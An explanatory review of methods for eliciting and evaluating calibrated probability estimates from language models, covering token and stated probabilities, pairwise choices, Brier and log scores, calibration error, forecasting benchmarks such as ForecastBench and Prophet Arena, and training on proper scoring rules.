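# Eliciting calibrated probability estimates from language models whose choices are inconsistent

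## What it means to get a probability from a language model

A large language model writes text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing a token from that distribution, and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. People now ask these models for probabilities, such as how likely a patient is to have a disease or a stock is to fall. Eliciting a probability means using some procedure to get a number between 0 and 1 from the model for an event. Users want that number to be calibrated, meaning that of all the events to which a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent happen.

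There are several ways to get a probability from a language model, and they often give different numbers. Suppose an experimenter wants the model's probability that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow. She can look at the weight the model's output distribution puts on "yes" and on "no" (a token probability). She can ask the model for a percentage (a stated probability). Or she can make the model choose, between Oslo and another city or between taking and refusing a bet, and infer a probability from the choice.

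### Token probabilities

Token probabilities look like the obvious place to start, because the model really does compute them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out what is wrong with taking them at face value. A next-token probability belongs to a token, not to a claim about the world, and it measures how likely that token is to come next in a text. Their remedy is to put the question "Is it the case that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and to compare assent with dissent, leaving every other reply out:

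probability of rain = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

The simplest version uses "yes" to represent all assent and "no" to represent all dissent. Suppose the model puts 0.54 on "yes", 0.18 on "no" and the remaining 0.28 on other openings, such as a refusal to predict the weather. The raw 0.54 is too low because the total includes those other openings. Dividing it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives 0.54/0.72, or 0.75.

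Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that this ratio generally does not measure how likely rain is. They distinguish three distributions over the same words. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model that continues a sentence about the coin will write "heads" as often as such texts do, and models lean towards "heads" anyway. A model that is rewarded for predicting the toss accurately should answer "heads" every time, giving "heads" a probability of 1. The user wants the third distribution, a faithful report of the chance of heads, which is still 0.7. Likewise, in the Oslo case, a model whose evidence supports a 70 per cent chance of rain should put nearly all its weight on "yes" when predicting, so the assent ratio is close to 1. Many researchers have called this overconfidence, but Wagner and Abend consider that label a category error because the distribution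 over answers was never supposed to match the probability of rain.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs, while one that developers have trained further for truthfulness might. But according to Wagner and Abend, this further training turns the output distribution into a distribution over best answers. If both are right, token probabilities are less suited to measuring degrees of belief in the models that are more likely to have them.

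The same disagreement arises over an older result. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) relies on token probabilities because Hu and Levy found in 2023 that models' answers to questions about language diverge systematically from those probabilities, with a larger gap the further the question moves from plain continuation. Wagner and Abend accept that the gap exists but interpret it differently. They argue that after "The keys to the cabinet", the model should assign each next word a probability that matches how often it follows in real texts, but if the prompt asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should nearly always give the most common one.

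The token probability of an answer also depends on the text that comes before it, so "the token probability of rain" is a definite quantity only if the experimenter also specifies the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and the model's stated confidence in it fixed, and changed only the context in which they measured the token score (the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens). Across five open models and four question-answering datasets, the mean score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one also rose, from .568 to .757, so the change was more than a uniform shift in scale, which would be easy to correct. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the context reversed whether the token score or the stated confidence looked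 better calibrated. The study used quiz answers rather than forecasts, and mostly small models, though the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) tries to fix the token-based approach. In his example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing for a patient. One prompt gives the phrases probabilities of .45 and .15, and a reworded prompt gives .20 and .40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the shared meaning stays at .60. His method adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then fits a correction on cases with a known reference answer. In his tests, the probabilities he derived from language beat the numbers the same models printed, but the reference for that comparison was a set of hand-audited readings of financial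 records, not later market outcomes. The result is decent evidence that printed numbers lose information, but little evidence about whether derived or printed probabilities forecast better.

### Stated probabilities

Wagner and Abend's argument leads them to recommend asking the model for the probability itself. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, a model that aims at accuracy has a reason to predict heads on every toss. It has no such reason to distort the chance when asked for it, because the accurate answer is 0.7. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they attribute this to faults in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training could fix, rather than to the method.

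However, a written number is also generated text. The "70" in "70 per cent" comes from a distribution over tokens that also gives some weight to "75" and "60", so a single written answer is one draw and doesn't show the spread. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average the candidate numbers, weighting each by its token probability. If the model puts 0.5 on "70", 0.3 on "75" and 0.2 on "60", the average is 69.5 per cent and the spread (the weighted standard deviation) is about 5 points.

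People round to multiples of five, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes. They also use round numbers to signal that they do not know the exact value, whereas "52" implies precision. Given these habits in human writing, a model's "70" could be an estimate of 0.70 or a conventional way to write "fairly likely". The paper also distinguishes expressing an uncertainty that another method has measured from measuring and expressing it in one step. A plain request for a percentage does both in one step, so there is no separate measurement to check the number against.

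A model's probabilities can be coarse without being contradictory, as when it writes "70" for everything between 65 and 75. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turns a number into a phrase and then turns the phrase back into a number. The second number may differ from the first because the model uses only a few distinct values, which makes some error unavoidable, or because its two translations disagree with each other.

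### Choices

In a pairwise comparison, the experimenter makes the model choose between two items instead of stating a number. In this report, the question is mostly "which event is more likely?" In a typical procedure, described in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), the experimenter labels the two items with random letters, presents them in both orders and under several wordings, samples the model repeatedly, discards replies that name neither letter, and counts how often the model chooses each item.

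A model's responses to bets can put bounds on the probability it assigns to an event. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) includes bets that gain *r* points if the event occurs and lose one point if it does not. If rain has probability *p*, a bet on it gains *pr* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that accepts the bet at *r* = 2 and refuses it at *r* = 1 therefore acts as if the probability of rain were between one third and one half. This inference assumes that the model's choices depend only on the average gain, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain different behaviour in betting prompts.

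A model's stated probabilities and its choices can also carry different information. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, collected probabilities and decisions on medical cases in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

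### Five kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" covers several different faults, which are easy to run together. With the Oslo forecast they look like this:

- Repetition: the model writes 70 per cent, and to the same prompt a minute later, 55.
- Order or wording: it picks whichever city the prompt names first.
- Intransitive cycle: it picks Oslo over Paris, Paris over Madrid, and Madrid over Oslo.
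- Broken axioms: it puts rain at 90 per cent and no rain at 60.
- Bet against number: it puts rain at 60 per cent and refuses a bet that pays 2 to 1.

Some of the seemingly random variation in a model's repeated probability estimates comes from differences in the reasoning it writes before each one. Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case from two models, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the passages.

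Position effects are systematic, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects for them by averaging the choice probabilities over the two orders before any further modelling. If Oslo wins 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, the corrected figure is 60 per cent. This cancels the position effect, but a better prompt might have produced a different figure.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) breaks the probability axioms into three checks on stated probabilities. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, rain before noon can't be more likely than rain at any time that day, and the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found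 that models' judgements often fail such tests and deviate systematically, as people's do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, still report substantial incoherence in forecasts about stock returns. They measure it by the profit from a Dutch book, which is a set of bets at the model's own probabilities that loses the model money whatever happens. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse.

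The bet in the example has a 60 per cent chance of winning 2 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1, so it gains 0.8 points on average. Refusing the bet contradicts the stated probability only if points are all that matters.

### What a cycle rules out and a ranking leaves open

A cycle is a harder problem than it may appear. Write P(O), P(P) and P(M) for the probabilities of rain in Oslo, Paris and Madrid. If the three choices report which event is likelier, then

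P(O) > P(P), P(P) > P(M) and P(M) > P(O).

The first two inequalities give P(O) > P(M), but the last one contradicts this, so no three numbers satisfy all of them. This follows only from the fact that numbers are ordered, not from the rules of probability, so no other kind of numerical score would fit either. The choices can be reconciled only by reading each one as "at least as likely", in which case all three probabilities must be equal and the model was breaking ties.

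A single cycle may be an accident. If a model chooses at random with equal odds in each of the three comparisons among three options, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study of seven moral principles, uses two standards for noisy choices. The weaker one requires a single order that the model's choices follow at least half the time for every pair. The stricter one requires them to follow it at least nine times in ten. A model that follows the order exactly nine times in ten, with independent answers, still produces a cycle in 9 per cent of sets of three comparisons. If each comparison is repeated many times and the majority choices form a cycle, the model violates even the weaker standard.

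Suppose the model's choices contain no cycles, and it always ranks rain as more likely in Oslo than in Paris, and more likely in Paris than in Madrid. The probabilities could be 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, or they could be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both sets give the same answer to every pairwise question, yet someone offered an even bet on rain in Oslo should take it in the first case and refuse it in the second. How often each event wins adds some information, and the Bradley–Terry model turns those frequencies into one score per event, but the scores still have to be converted into probabilities.

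### What to report

An experimenter may therefore end up with a token ratio of 0.95 for rain in Oslo, stated probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55, and a refused bet that suggests a probability below one third. To judge which estimate to report, if any, she has to compare forecasts with outcomes over many days, since one wet or dry day in Oslo cannot show that 0.70 was wrong. Agreement among the answers is not enough, because a model that put rain at 100 per cent and no rain at 0 every day, and bet accordingly, would pass every check above and still be wrong on each dry day.

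Researchers interpret a language model's probabilities in three main ways. The first view is that the model's conflicting answers are noisy signs of a single latent degree of belief, which an observer can infer from many responses and use to predict the others, as Smolin and Wilder report for highly capable models. The second is that no such degree of belief exists. Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor's forecasts are bound to be incoherent and its choices intransitive. The third is that an honest report gives a range, such as a lower and an upper probability of rain, without singling out any value within it as correct.

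## How calibration is measured against outcomes

To test a model's forecasts, an evaluator has to collect many of them, wait until each event has happened or can no longer happen, and compare the forecasts with the outcomes. She can then measure calibration and accuracy, which is how close the forecasts came to the outcomes. Accuracy depends partly on calibration and partly on how well the model tells likely events from unlikely ones, so a model can do well on calibration and badly on accuracy, or the reverse.

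### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for everything always scores 0.25, so an average score near 0.25 is no better than guessing with no information.

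The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above 0, and higher is better. A forecast of a 0.7 chance of rain scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it doesn't. The log and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, and it is only slightly worse, at 0.998, after a forecast of 0.001. The log score drops from −4.6 to −6.9, and a forecast of exactly 0 would score minus infinity.

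A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, she expects

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Her report has no effect on the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The log score is also strictly proper. The absolute difference between *p* and *o* is not proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so she should exaggerate.

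Counting correct answers also fails to separate a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.6 and one who says 1 are both predicting "yes", so both are right 60 per cent of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40 respectively.

### Calibration curves and Murphy's decomposition

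To draw a calibration curve, the evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups, often ten of equal width, and plots each group's mean forecast against the share of its events that happened. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group) × |observed frequency − mean forecast|

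Suppose a model makes ten forecasts, with these results:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Seven forecasts were on the right side of 0.5 and scored 0.04 each, and three were on the wrong side and scored 0.64 each, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.22.

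In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, here 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0² = 0.02. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Four of the ten events happened, so the overall frequency is 0.4. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and this overall frequency, here 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before. The split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are the same, but grouping different forecasts together leaves a small remainder. Yang and colleagues describe Murphy's reliability term as the ECE, but reliability squares the gaps and the ECE does not, so here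 reliability is 0.02 and the ECE is 0.10.

A forecaster who says 0.4 every time has a reliability term and an ECE of 0, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is also 0 and her Brier score is 0.24. The model with the ECE of 0.10 is more accurate because its forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. Replacing its 0.8s with 0.6s would lower its reliability term to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20. An evaluator with enough past outcomes can repair calibration in this way, but relabelling the constant 0.4 would not produce any resolution.

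A good Brier score does not prove that a forecaster is calibrated. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can still score well if it is good at separating events that happen from events that don't. Overconfidence matters to anyone who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of a decision, because the decision depends on the number itself.

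Uncertainty also makes raw Brier scores from different question sets incomparable. If only 5 per cent of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 0.05 scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events.

### Intervals for quantities

When a question asks for a quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Oslo, the forecaster can give an interval that she expects to contain the value with, say, 90 per cent probability. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 90 per cent. However, useless intervals can easily reach this target. For example, a forecaster would have 90 per cent coverage if she answered "between −100 and 100 degrees" on nine days and "exactly 400 degrees" on the tenth.

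The Winkler interval score deals with this by adding a penalty for width. For an interval from *l* to *u* with intended coverage 1 − *α*, it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the true value falls outside the interval)

A lower score is better. For a 90 per cent interval, *α* is 0.1, so each degree by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 points to the score. If the forecast is for the day's high temperature, an interval from 8 to 14 degrees scores 6, its width, when the high is 12, and 6 + 20 = 26 when the high is 15. An interval from 6 to 16 degrees scores 10 on both days. If every miss is by one degree, the narrower interval has the better average score as long as it misses on fewer than one day in five.

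None of this applies directly to a probability range for a single event. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, the outcome is either 1 (rain) or 0 (no rain), so it never falls within that range.

### What can go wrong

The ECE depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Suppose a model makes five forecasts of 0.6, of which four come true, and five of 0.8, of which three come true. With separate groups the ECE is 0.20. With a single group for everything above 0.5, the mean forecast is 0.7, the observed frequency is 0.7, and the ECE is 0.

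The ECE also depends on sample size, and small samples make forecasters look worse calibrated than they are. If five events each have a true chance of 0.8, three or fewer will happen 26 per cent of the time. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with five forecasts of 0.8 and five of 0.2, the ECE averages 0.13, which is more than the 0.10 in the table above, so that table is not evidence of miscalibration. With 500 forecasts in each group, the average falls to about 0.014. Comparisons of accuracy also need large samples. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial added noise still beats a perfect one 24 per cent of the time in a 50-question tournament.

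Related questions make a sample look larger than it is. "Who will win the NBA championship?" becomes one yes-or-no question per team, and a single result settles all of them. Yang and colleagues' dataset contains 72,136 yes-or-no questions but only 1,367 underlying events, about 53 questions per event. They average the Brier score within each event first, so an event with a hundred candidates counts once. But their definition of ECE counts individual questions, so long lists of candidates with almost no chance could dominate it.

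A model may also have seen the outcome in training, in which case its forecast is partly a memory. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a crowd forecast. They treat questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as later than the models' training data, but they list training cutoffs of July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models. Those three could have seen some of the answers, though it is not clear that they benefited. Opus 4.1, the one Claude model with an earlier cutoff, had the best score, and all four Claude models did slightly better on the later questions than on those from before 2025, when memory would have the opposite effect. A difference in the mix of questions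 between the two periods could still hide an effect of memory.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* describes a partial remedy, in which the system answers a question as of a past date and can look up only information published before then. For instance, a system dated 1 July 2026 has to predict whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6 per cent. This restricts what the system can look up but cannot remove anything the model learned in training.

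Finally, most of the questions scored resolve within months. A benchmark that has run for six months can only score questions that resolved within six months, and forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, makes this criticism of a rival's quarterly tournaments in *Not So Fast*, and it applies to most of the evidence below. There is much less evidence on whether events five years away happen 70 per cent of the time when a model gives them a 70 per cent probability.

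### How live question sets work

The surest way to keep outcomes out of the training data is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, takes its questions from open prediction markets and adds 20 events a day. Every model receives the same news sources and market prices, so differences in search ability don't affect the comparison. Prophet Arena excludes forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolves, because those mostly measure access to the latest news.

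The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench releases questions in rounds of 500. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and half are generated from databases using templates such as "Will this economic series rise by a given date?" The Institute waits 50 days before it ranks a new model because its 2025 report *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that reliable estimates need about that many days of forecasts.

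Forecasters on ForecastBench answer different questions at different times, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

index = 100 × (1 − √(mean adjusted Brier score))

Higher scores on the index are better, and always answering 0.5 would score about 50 on questions of average difficulty. For a market question, the main leaderboard uses the market's squared error as the difficulty. If the market's probability is 0.9, a forecaster's is 0.8 and the event fails to happen, the forecaster's squared error of 0.64 minus the market's 0.81 gives −0.17, which counts in her favour.

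Because of this adjustment, index values from different dates are not comparable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, shows that the human experts' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The index fell because new questions had raised the average difficulty used in the formula.

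Dominus also points out that forecasters on the main leaderboard see a market price for each market question. A model that repeats a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated, whatever its own estimate would have been. The Institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, and copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The test without the price is the relevant one for finding out what probability a model itself assigns, and on that test the baseline models did barely better than answering 0.5 to every question.

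Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each model only the question, with no price or news. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the observed base rate. Of two smaller Qwen models, one was no better than that constant forecast and the other was significantly worse. The Claude models' unaided probabilities therefore carry some information about individual events, but not much.

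### The newest scores for models, crowds and experts

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute still ranked superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, above every model on ForecastBench. In July 2026, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search process. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this does not show that the two are equally accurate.

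The human data in this comparison are also limited, because the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure, and that developers now know where the database questions come from and can prepare for them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the Institute itself concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

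Dominus calculates a Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the market on the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, which puts the superforecasters ahead by 0.017. Cassi's system led the market by 0.022 on its own questions. Of the 527 sets of forecasts Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests.

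Murphy's decomposition would predict leads this small. Two forecasters who answer the same questions face the same uncertainty term, so their scores can differ only through resolution and reliability. *Foresight Arena* (2026) argues that a busy market is already close to calibrated, so a rival can beat it only through better resolution, and the rival's own miscalibration reduces that gain. The paper estimates the likely net gain at 0.01 to 0.03.

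Prophet Arena's results are older, covering events that resolved before 11 October 2025, but they report calibration separately. Three quarters of the events were sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 also had a lower ECE than the market (0.042 against 0.069). This does not fit well with the idea that markets are close to calibrated, though the way the ECE counts related questions may be part of the reason. The two measures ranked some models differently. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.219 against 0.197) but better calibrated (0.060 against 0.067).

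Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a third live comparison, FutureEval, in which its Pro Forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten Pros beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot. According to the Hindustan Times, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, for the first time in September 2026.

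These headline results measure accuracy, often of whole systems that search, combine several models and may be given a market price. They are good evidence that language models can forecast, but much weaker evidence about whether the probability a single model writes in reply to one prompt is calibrated.

### Training on scoring rules

A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to an honest report, so developers can also use it as a training signal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events, giving it only articles from before each forecast date. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and they scored each answer against the outcome. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

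They repeated this with five strictly proper scoring rules: the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score, and two "beta" scores, one giving more weight to errors at low probabilities and the other to errors near 0.5. They then tested each model on 965 new questions.

| Training rule | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
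| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five versions of the model improved on the original. Because 28.5 per cent of the test events happened, a constant forecast of 0.285 would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training on the log or Brier score more than doubled the model's improvement over that constant forecast. This supports Wagner and Abend's claim that better training can fix poor calibration in stated probabilities.

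The rules gave different results, even though they all have the same ideal answer, because training has a limited number of steps and the size of each step depends on the difference in score between sampled answers. Suppose an event happens after the model has written 0.02 in one answer and 0.10 in another. The log scores of those two answers differ by 1.61, about nine times the difference between the log scores for 0.5 and 0.6. With the Brier score, the first difference is less than twice the second. Training on the log score therefore pushes much harder against overconfident low forecasts than training on the Brier score does.

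The evidence for the ranking of the rules is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. The main comparison used one training run per rule. When the researchers ran log and Brier training three times each, log training scored slightly better even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the ECE of the log-trained models ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. This variation between identical set-ups is about as large as most of the differences between rules.

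### Whose answer it is

Calibration scores also depend on how the evaluator asks. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one of its four possible answers, and asked the models how confident they were that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the models gave a percentage, their confidence was on average 18 points higher for the answer presented as their own, and the ECE was 0.18 higher. Confidence expressed in words or measured by token probability shifted in the same direction, as it did in GPT-5.2.

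The researchers recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which improved calibration in their experiment. Some of that gain may have come simply from lowering the model's confidence overall. They asked about all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the answers were correct, and any general drop in confidence would bring an overconfident model closer to 25 per cent. A model that said 25 per cent every time would have had an ECE of 0. The experiment also used quiz answers, and calibration may behave differently on forecasts of events. Yang and colleagues found that calibration on their forecasting questions stayed stable for most models when they varied the prompt, though they checked this on only 100 events.

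### Coherent and calibrated are different things

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also added up each model's confidence over the four options. Only one option can be right, so the total should be 100 per cent. Across the three methods it averaged between 198 and 315 per cent when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135 and 243 per cent when they appeared as the user's. These confidence estimates are both incoherent and badly calibrated, but one fault can occur without the other.

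Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain on each of ten days in Oslo. These probabilities are coherent, but if it rains on only six of the days, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3.

The second model assigns rain a probability of 0.8 on five of the days, of which four are wet, and 0.4 on the other five, of which two are wet. It assigns no rain a probability of 0.4 every day, and four of the ten days are dry. Events given 0.8 happen four times in five, and events given 0.4 happen six times in fifteen, so the ECE is 0. But the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1.2 on half the days and 0.8 on the rest, so the model would lose 0.2 points every day to a Dutch book of one-point bets.

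## The view that pairwise choices reveal one scale of likelihood

The case for a single scale of likelihood treats a model's inconsistent choices as noisy measurements, like the different readings a cheap kitchen scale gives for the same bag of flour, which a cook would average. Each event has one score for the model, every comparison adds some random error, and the model picks whichever event comes out higher that time. If so, the model will often contradict itself about events with similar scores and rarely about events with very different ones. Cycles will also appear by chance among events that are nearly tied, so finding a few does not refute the idea.

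There is some evidence for both predictions. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o which of two statements was more probable, given a short context for each. As the gap between the probabilities people had assigned to the two statements grew, GPT-4o agreed with people's ordering more often and put more of its token probability on one answer.

*LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) counted the cycles in seven models' choices. Each model compared 100 passages in pairs by relevance to a search query, seeing each pair in both orders, and a pair was treated as tied if the choice changed with the order. Of the 161,700 possible sets of three passages, only about 10 to 105 were strict cycles, depending on the model, whereas random choices without ties would have produced about 40,000. Most of the other inconsistencies had two ties and one clear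 choice, such as A tied with B, B tied with C, and C chosen over A. A single scale would produce this pattern if the model could not detect small differences. The count makes the models look more consistent than they are, because treating reversals as ties removes many of the close pairs in which cycles are most likely. The models also judged relevance to a query, not the probability of an event.

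Comparisons may also contain information that stated probabilities lack. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half the questions across 12 datasets. Identical scores cannot be used to rank those questions, but direct comparisons might be.

### From choices to scores

Suppose an experimenter wants to place 30 events on one scale. They form 435 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 870 questions, and asking each question five times takes 4,350. With hundreds of events she would have to sample the pairs. She then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each event a score *s* and assumes that

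P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because the log-odds of choosing A over B equal *s*_A − *s*_B.

The fitting program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, each event's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the experimenter compared every pair equally often, ranking the events by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. If she compared only a sample of the pairs, the scores also depend on which opponents each event faced. An event that won every comparison has no best finite score, because a higher score always fits slightly better. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty for large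 scores.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units but update the scores after each comparison. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was a surprise. With the chess scale of 400 and a maximum step of 32 points, an event that beats an equal opponent at 1,000 rises to 1,016 while the other falls to 984. If it beats the same opponent again, it gains only 14.5 points, because it was already the favourite. The final ratings depend on the order of the results, unlike those from a Bradley–Terry fit, so Shrivastava and colleagues run through the data several times.

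TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in games, stores an estimated score for each event and the uncertainty about that score. A new event's score changes a lot after each result at first, and less as results accumulate. The experimenter can use the uncertainty to see which events need more comparisons. In practice, the choice of method seems to matter little. The three methods differed on average by no more than 0.4 percentage points for the two models whose results Shrivastava and colleagues report in most detail.

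### Correcting for order and estimating error

All of this assumes that the errors are random, but a preference for whichever event comes first is systematic, so repeating the question in the same order does not remove it. The experimenter can average the choice probabilities over the two orders, as in the Oslo example, which gave 60 per cent. Zeng and colleagues instead average the log-odds, assuming that position adds a fixed amount to them. If the model chooses Oslo 80 per cent of the time when Oslo is listed first and 40 per cent when it is listed second, their method gives 62 per cent. If those figures are 99 and 60 per cent, averaging probabilities gives 79.5 per cent and averaging log-odds gives 92 per cent. Which method is better depends on how position affects the model's choices.

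The experimenter can also add a term for the order effect to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate it along with the scores. Li (2025) tried this in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, with limited success. The ranking settled after a few rounds of fitting, but the scores kept growing, and the best estimate of the order effect was often at the edge of the range Li searched.

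Li's main contribution is a way to estimate how often a model's choices are wrong without knowing the right answers. The method assumes that each choice is wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the other choices and of the order in which the options appear. If the experimenter asks about a pair in both orders, the two answers contradict each other when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*). When GPT-4.1 mini judged which of two short poems was better, its two answers contradicted each other on 39 per cent of pairs. Setting 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) equal to 0.39 gives an error rate of about 27 per cent.

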